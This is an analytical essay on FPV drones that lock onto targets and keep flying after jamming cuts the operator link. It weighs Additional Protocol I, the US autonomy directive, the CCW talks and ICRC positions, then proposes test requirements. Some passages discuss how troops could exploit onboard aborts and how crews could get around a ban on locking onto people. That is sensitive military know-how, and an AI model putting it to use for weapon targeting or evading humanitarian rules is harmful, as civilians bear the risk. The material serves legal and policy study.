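Ukraine and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

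When jamming cuts both radio channels, the crew may never learn of a problem, so nothing "becomes apparent" to them. The case is harder if the crew still has the reconnaissance feed. They may see children reach the truck ten seconds before impact and have no way to stop the drone. The law can hardly require them to send a command that can't arrive, just as nobody expects a gunner to recall an artillery shell. It is more reasonable to ask whether they should have launched a weapon they couldn't recall at a truck on that street. On this reading, the duty to cancel doesn't ban target lock, but it makes the decision before the lock more important.

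Governments have been discussing more specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The Congressional Research Service notes that countries still have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Depending on the definition, a new agreement might not cover target lock, since a human selects the target.

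An expert group under the convention adopted a report on autonomous weapons in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down. The recommendations could influence a later treaty, but they don't oblige any army to fit its drones with a way to stop, whatever they contain on human intervention or deactivation.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November and had the chance to turn the discussion into law. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". By about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was for an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Ninety minutes later,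 the proposal no longer included that phrase, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

The conference produced no new international rule on intervention or deactivation. It decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no clear content or legal status, and either the United States or Russia can veto a rule later. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, and writes for a newsletter that plainly favours a treaty, but the quoted wording supports the main point whether or not one agrees about the blame.

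### The clauses sorted

The table shows how each clause would apply if jamming cut off all commands to an FPV after a pilot had locked it onto a target. Where a clause has more than one plausible meaning, the last column gives the reason.

| Clause | What it depends on | How it applies to the locked drone |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-supervised weapons: operators can intervene and end engagements (US directive, both versions) | Live link | A jammed radio drone would fail, but the clause covers only weapons that select their own targets |
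| Obtain operator input before continuing outside the intended limits (US directive, 2023) | Live link | Without a link, the drone must end the attack by itself |
| Category 2 on the strength of operator intervention (Military Standard 882E) | Live link | The software moves to category 1 unless an independent onboard mechanism can step in |
| No new targets after communications fail (US directive, 2012 only) | Decision before link loss | The drone may continue to the marked target |
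| Terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous (US directive, both versions) | Decision before link loss | The pilot selected the target or a specific group |
| Homing munitions count as semi-autonomous (US directive, both versions) | Decision before link loss | The crew must choose a place and time in which the seeker is likely to find only the chosen target |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (US directive, both versions) | Decision before link loss, probably | The directive doesn't require judgment to continue until impact |
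| Hit a moving vehicle with hands off the controls (Ukraine's September 2026 test) | Decision before link loss | The pilot marks the vehicle and then does nothing |
| Procedures to deactivate system functions (US directive, both versions) | Unclear | The clause doesn't specify when they must work |
| Ability to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave (US directive, 2023) | Unclear | This could mean one drone in flight or a whole faulty model |
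| Human verification in the final stages (Ukraine's reported rules) | Unclear | This could mean at the lock or during the dive, and might cover only interceptors |
| Cancel the attack if a problem becomes apparent (Additional Protocol I) | Unclear | The crew may see the problem and be unable to act |
| An instrument to be elaborated by consensus (CCW, November 2026) | Unclear | It has no agreed content yet |

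## Whether requirements should still demand takeover

No wording can make a drone obey commands that it doesn't receive. The case for rewriting rules that demand operator takeover can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Buyers and lawmakers require takeover so that a human can correct errors after the attack begins.
2. In the terminal phase under jamming, no human can correct them.
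3. A requirement that a weapon cannot meet in the conditions where troops will use it either bars the weapon or protects no one.
4. So buyers and lawmakers must either enforce the takeover requirement as a bar on such attacks or replace it.

The argument looks valid, but each premise is open to a reasonable objection, and the objection to premise 3 changes the conclusion.

### Testing the premises

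The purpose of requiring human control may be to ensure that a person thinks carefully before the attack, rather than to correct errors. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation that took this view at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation pointed out that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, by "reflexively pressing a button" to approve whatever the software recommended.

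That is a good reason to care about the pilot's decision at the lock, but a poor reason to demand takeover, which only makes a difference after the lock. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has wanted both kinds of control. In a paper for the same talks, ICRC (2019) called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for autonomous weapons. Premise 1 seems right about rules that require intervention during an attack.

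Premise 2 is too strong, because some links survive jamming. A fibre-optic cable is immune to it, and a slow stop signal might reach a drone 150 metres from a weak jammer. Nobody has published how often operators keep a usable link after the lock. But the premise is true of many attacks on targets with jammers, and those are the attacks for which armies most want target lock.

Premise 3 leaves out a third possibility, that a takeover requirement could apply only while a link exists. Suppose crews make 1,000 locked attacks, jamming cuts the link in 700 of them, and 50 of the 1,000 go wrong after the lock. If errors are equally common with and without a link, 15 of the 50 happen while the pilot can still act. If pilots catch two-thirds of those, takeover prevents 10 wrong strikes, so the requirement would still protect people.

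This benefit could disappear, however, if commanders approve attacks closer to civilians because they believe a pilot can always intervene. If the number of errors rose by a quarter, from 50 to 62.5, and takeover still prevented only a fifth of them, 50 would remain, as many as without takeover. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warns of this sort of false comfort, arguing that "human-in-the-loop" is becoming a meaningless phrase that manufacturers and armies use to reassure the public.

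So the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one stated. A ministry can keep a takeover requirement for drones that still have a link, but it needs another rule for drones that have lost it, and it shouldn't count the takeover requirement as protection for the people those drones might hit.

### Would the human correct anything?

Andrew Hoskins objects that operators come under pressure to defer to the machine, a problem that would apply even if every link worked perfectly. In the scenario UNITED24 Media describes, everyone is happy if an operator agrees with the AI and is right, but Hoskins says it changes nothing if the operator disagrees and later proves to have been right.

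The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, an analysis of front-line practice in Ukraine, gives some support to this. It describes safeguards that exist in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review. An operator with three drones diving at once is in nearly the same position.

Hoskins's claim doesn't show that all human control is illusory. A pilot flying one drone can still decide whether to strike, as the pilot from the 414th Brigade did when sparing a surrendering soldier.

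The claim is also hard to use against target lock, because if operators would defer to the software anyway, losing the link makes very little difference. In that case, the effort should go into the software and the limits on its use. Hoskins is in fact fairly tolerant of battlefield AI, and says that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can.

### Require a link, or forbid the attack

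One answer is to enforce the requirement literally. Crews would attack only with a link that lasts until it is too late for the drone to turn away, and a drone that lost its link earlier would abort. Among the major organisations, the ICRC comes closest to supporting this in its 2019 wording. However, it was writing about weapons that find their own targets, and a pilot has already chosen the target when a drone locks on.

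A takeover requirement is attractive because a person could still respond to a surrender or a passing child. It would also be easy to implement in one respect, because a drone can detect that it has stopped receiving a signal, even though it can't reliably detect that it is following the wrong truck.

Requiring that an operator can always take over would do severe military harm, because radio-controlled drones would have to abort whenever jamming cut the link. A working jammer would then protect a truck from all of them without bringing any down. Fibre-optic drones could replace some of them at short range. Beyond that, a commander might use artillery instead, but nobody can recall a shell either. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European policy think tank cep, argues that limits based on human control put the countries that accept them at a disadvantage unless others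 are verifiably bound by them too. Russia shows no sign of accepting such a limit.

A link also doesn't ensure that the operator will spare civilians. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026) describes an attack on a market in Kherson on 4 August. A Russian drone turned towards Yuriy, a 52-year-old trader setting out vegetables beside his van. He held up a handful of garlic to the camera to show the operator that he wasn't a soldier. The drone exploded anyway, leaving him with concussion and shrapnel wounds.

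This is a serious objection to treating an operator link as sufficient, but a weaker one to requiring it, because the same kind of link has let other pilots spare people. A link requirement helps when the crew wants to avoid killing civilians, and it must be backed by prosecution for crews that don't.

A milder version of the requirement would be much less of a burden. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that if an attacker could feasibly use another weapon that allows human intervention before the strike, the duty to take precautions may require the attacker to use it. The passage concerns autonomous weapons, but the duty covers every attack. By this reasoning, a crew with a fibre-optic drone within reach of a truck on a busy street should use that drone and keep the jammed radio drone for targets the cable can't reach.

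### Treat the lock as the last human decision

Ukrainian officials and manufacturers have in effect chosen instead to let the human decision end at target lock, as it does with a homing missile. The defence ministry recommends buying target-lock modules, while its reported rules require a person to verify the target. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian developers stress human control over lethal targeting, but that the battlefield is creating pressure to loosen that control. TAF, which also makes jammers, advertises a module that it says can hit a target precisely even after communication is lost.

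Wood and colleagues, who quote that advertisement, make the best academic case for this view. They argue that last-mile autonomy lets people plan in advance for a lost link, in line with the law and the aims of the mission. They think the remaining problems are generally reliability, predictability and mistaken targeting, all of which an army already has to deal with when it buys a homing missile.

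The ICRC's 2026 paper is compatible with this position but doesn't endorse it. It states that "locking on" to a target defined beforehand doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous, and it excludes weapons with only that kind of autonomy from its analysis.

Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, draws the line less clearly. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) covers weapons that apply force in response to sensor inputs rather than an immediate human command, which seems to include a drone locked onto a target. But it adds that sensors in such weapons determine the specific object and the exact time and place of the attack. A pilot who marks a truck has chosen the object and, to within a few seconds and a few dozen metres, the time and place. The drone is therefore probably outside the definition until its software loses that truck and starts looking for it again.

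The drawback of this answer is that nothing after the lock can change the outcome, so the result depends on how good the pilot's decision was and how well the software carries it out. Wood and colleagues themselves doubt that the software in South Korea's Cheongeom missile was trained on enough data for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and probably kill the people inside. Its makers used more than 800,000 frames, which is only 3.7 hours of video at 60 frames a second, or a little over nine hours at cinema speed.

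*Operationalising human control*, an article on the military discussion site Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input in earlier phases of a decision "cannot substitute" for control while the weapon is in use. A lock at 400 metres, 14 seconds before impact, can fairly be counted as part of that use, but this argument becomes less convincing as the guidance range grows. At 2,000 metres, the last human decision is more than a minute old when the drone arrives. The ICRC's paper adds that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel the attack continues while it is under way.

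The difficulty is that the missile comparison sets no limit on how old the decision may be at impact. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. A rule that the lock is the final decision could slow that down, but only if it also set a maximum distance or time between lock and impact.

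### Replace takeover with limits and a tested abort

The ICRC's position now suits jammed drones better than it did in 2019, when the organisation treated human intervention as an absolute minimum for autonomous weapons. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC asks for supervision and timely intervention "to the maximum extent feasible" and, where that isn't feasible, a mechanism for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself. It would also limit the weapon's targets, operating time, area and number of attacks, and keep it away from civilians.

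ICRC (2026), a shorter advocacy paper from June, describes the combination of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest as widely supported. The paper is about weapons that select their own targets, but a ministry could apply the restrictions to target lock too. The great advantage of these restrictions is that they work without an operator link.

Some limits fit target lock better than others. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. An ordinary truck carrying soldiers is a military target only while they are using it, and the ICRC warns that a weapon designed to hit such trucks could easily hit similar ones full of fleeing civilians. That limit is less necessary when a pilot has looked at the particular truck being attacked. It would be more useful for restricting what the software may look for if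 it loses the truck.

An onboard abort would sometimes stop an attack that should have gone ahead. Russian troops could also exploit it, for example by parking empty buses beside their trucks if drones turned away from buses. Ukraine might have to accept some lost hits, or else keep the abort conditions secret and change them often.

A harder problem is whether anyone can trust the abort. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that AI systems are hard to test by traditional methods. The ICRC holds that a technical feature such as self-deactivation doesn't by itself satisfy an attacker's duty to take precautions. Both points are reasons not to rely on an abort alone, but they are weaker reasons against adding one to a drone that would otherwise always continue, provided that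 crews don't become less careful because of it.

### Prohibit some attacks whatever the link

In *Our policies*, Stop Killer Robots calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, "even when used with human control", so it would rule them out even if the operator never lost contact. It objects in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) that such weapons turn people into data for a machine to sort and attack, which undermines their dignity and exposes them to biased data sets. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a person's legal protection can change quickly before a strike.

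The concern about sorting applies less to target lock, since the pilot has picked out a particular soldier. But a person's protection can still change after the lock, because the soldier can surrender or be wounded, so that concern applies fully. Extending the ban to locks on people would therefore make sense even to someone who accepts locks on vehicles.

It would also disadvantage Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia and uses FPVs heavily against infantry. But the disadvantage may be smaller now than later, because current software still struggles to recognise soldiers on foot. The ICRC notes that the most successful bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had fielded the weapon.

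Crews could easily get around such a ban. A pilot who may not mark a soldier could mark the trench or truck the soldier is in, and the software would guide the drone to the same place. The rule would need to cover the purpose of the attack as well as the object marked, and investigators would find purpose much harder to prove.

A binding version of this ban isn't close. November's conference in Geneva agreed on no binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the supporters midway through the conference, but those states may not all support this ban.

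### A truck, and then a bus

Suppose a pilot locks onto an army truck parked on a town street. A jammer cuts the link when the drone is 400 metres away, which at 100 km/h leaves 14.4 seconds before impact. Five seconds later, a civilian bus pulls up alongside the truck. The drone is now about 260 metres away, with 9.4 seconds left.

With a link rule, the bus would survive. A radio drone would have aborted at 400 metres, before the bus arrived. A fibre-optic drone would still have a pilot, and 260 metres would be enough to turn away even if the pilot needed seven seconds to understand the scene. The truck would also escape, and if it kept its jammer on, it would escape every later radio drone.

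**If the lock is the last decision**, the drone continues and probably kills people on the bus. Whether anyone is to blame depends on what the crew could have foreseen. The chance that a bus arrives in a given 14.4 seconds is 1.2% if one passes every 20 minutes, and 12% if one passes every two minutes. Had the pilot locked on from 2,000 metres, the chance with a bus every 20 minutes would have been 6%. A crew could make a rough estimate like this before launch, and locking on to a target beside a busy bus stop would be hard to defend.

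**With limits and an abort**, the outcome depends largely on where the bus stops. Time and distance limits wouldn't help, because the truck hasn't moved and the attack is on schedule. A rule against attacks where civilians are present would have prevented this attack if the crew had applied it to the street before launching.

If the bus stops between the drone and the truck, it hides the truck and the match score falls. If the software then aborts, the drone misses the bus. But software that keeps flying toward the truck's predicted position, which is normally the better design, hits the bus. If the bus stops on the far side of the truck, the truck stays in view and the score stays high, so the drone would need a separate check for new vehicles near the target. Such a check might be feasible, because a 12-metre bus is about 17 pixels long at that distance with the low-resolution camera in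 the earlier examples.

**A ban on attacking people** wouldn't protect the bus, because the pilot marked a vehicle. It would protect a different group of people, and a government could combine it with any of the other answers.

### Three requirements that a drone could fail

Each of the first three answers can become a requirement with a clear test. The numbers below are illustrative and assume an attack speed of 100 km/h.

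For a link that holds:

> While a jammer of the stated power operates beside the target, the drone shall abort on the operator's command at any distance down to 100 metres. If it loses the link farther out than that, it shall abort within one second.

Testers would fly 30 attacks on a dummy truck, with the crew 10 km away and the jammer on throughout. The operator would order an abort in ten flights chosen at random, the testers would cut the link in another ten, and the remaining ten would have neither. The drone would fail if it hit the truck after an abort order or a cut link, or missed it in more than three of the remaining ten flights. Without those ten, a radio drone that lost its link and aborted every time would pass.

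For the lock as the last human decision, the thing to test is the decision:

> At the system's maximum lock-on range, operators using its own video shall mark as targets at least 80% of military vehicles and fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles.

Crews would watch recorded approaches to 300 civilian vehicles, including buses and ambulances, mixed with 100 military ones. The system would fail if they marked any civilian vehicle or fewer than 80 military ones. The test uses 300 civilian vehicles because of the 1% limit. Crews who wrongly marked one civilian vehicle in 100 would get through 300 without a mistake only about 5% of the time. This is strict, since even crews who made one mistake in 1,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. A drone that shows its pilot a truck four pixels long at 500 metres would almost certainly fail. To pass, its maker could fit a better camera or reduce the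 maximum lock distance.

For limits and an abort:

> Without a link, the drone shall strike only the marked vehicle, within 30 seconds of the lock and 50 metres of the marked position. It shall abort if another vehicle stops within five metres of the target at least four seconds before impact.

The drone flies 111 metres in four seconds, which gives the software up to three seconds to detect the second vehicle and the drone one second to swerve. Testers would block all commands and send a remote-controlled mock bus to either side of a parked truck at varying moments. They would also fly attacks with no bus, and hide or move the truck in other flights to check the time and distance limits. The drone would fail if it hit either vehicle after the bus had arrived early enough for it to swerve, if it broke a limit, or if it hit the truck in fewer than 80% of the flights without a bus.

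Thirty bus flights without a failure would be good evidence that the drone fails to abort less than 10% of the time. Equally good evidence for a rate below 1% would take about 300 flights without a failure. At $500 a drone, those 300 flights would use at most $150,000 worth of drones, a small sum compared with the cost of equipping an army.

Human Rights Watch's concern about testing would still apply, because results from a mock bus on a sunny range may not hold for a van at dusk in the rain. Testers could vary the vehicles and the weather, but they would also have to repeat the flights when the software changed. According to the ICRC's paper, states must carry out a new legal review whenever a modification alters how a weapon functions, and an update that makes a drone less likely to abort would surely require one.
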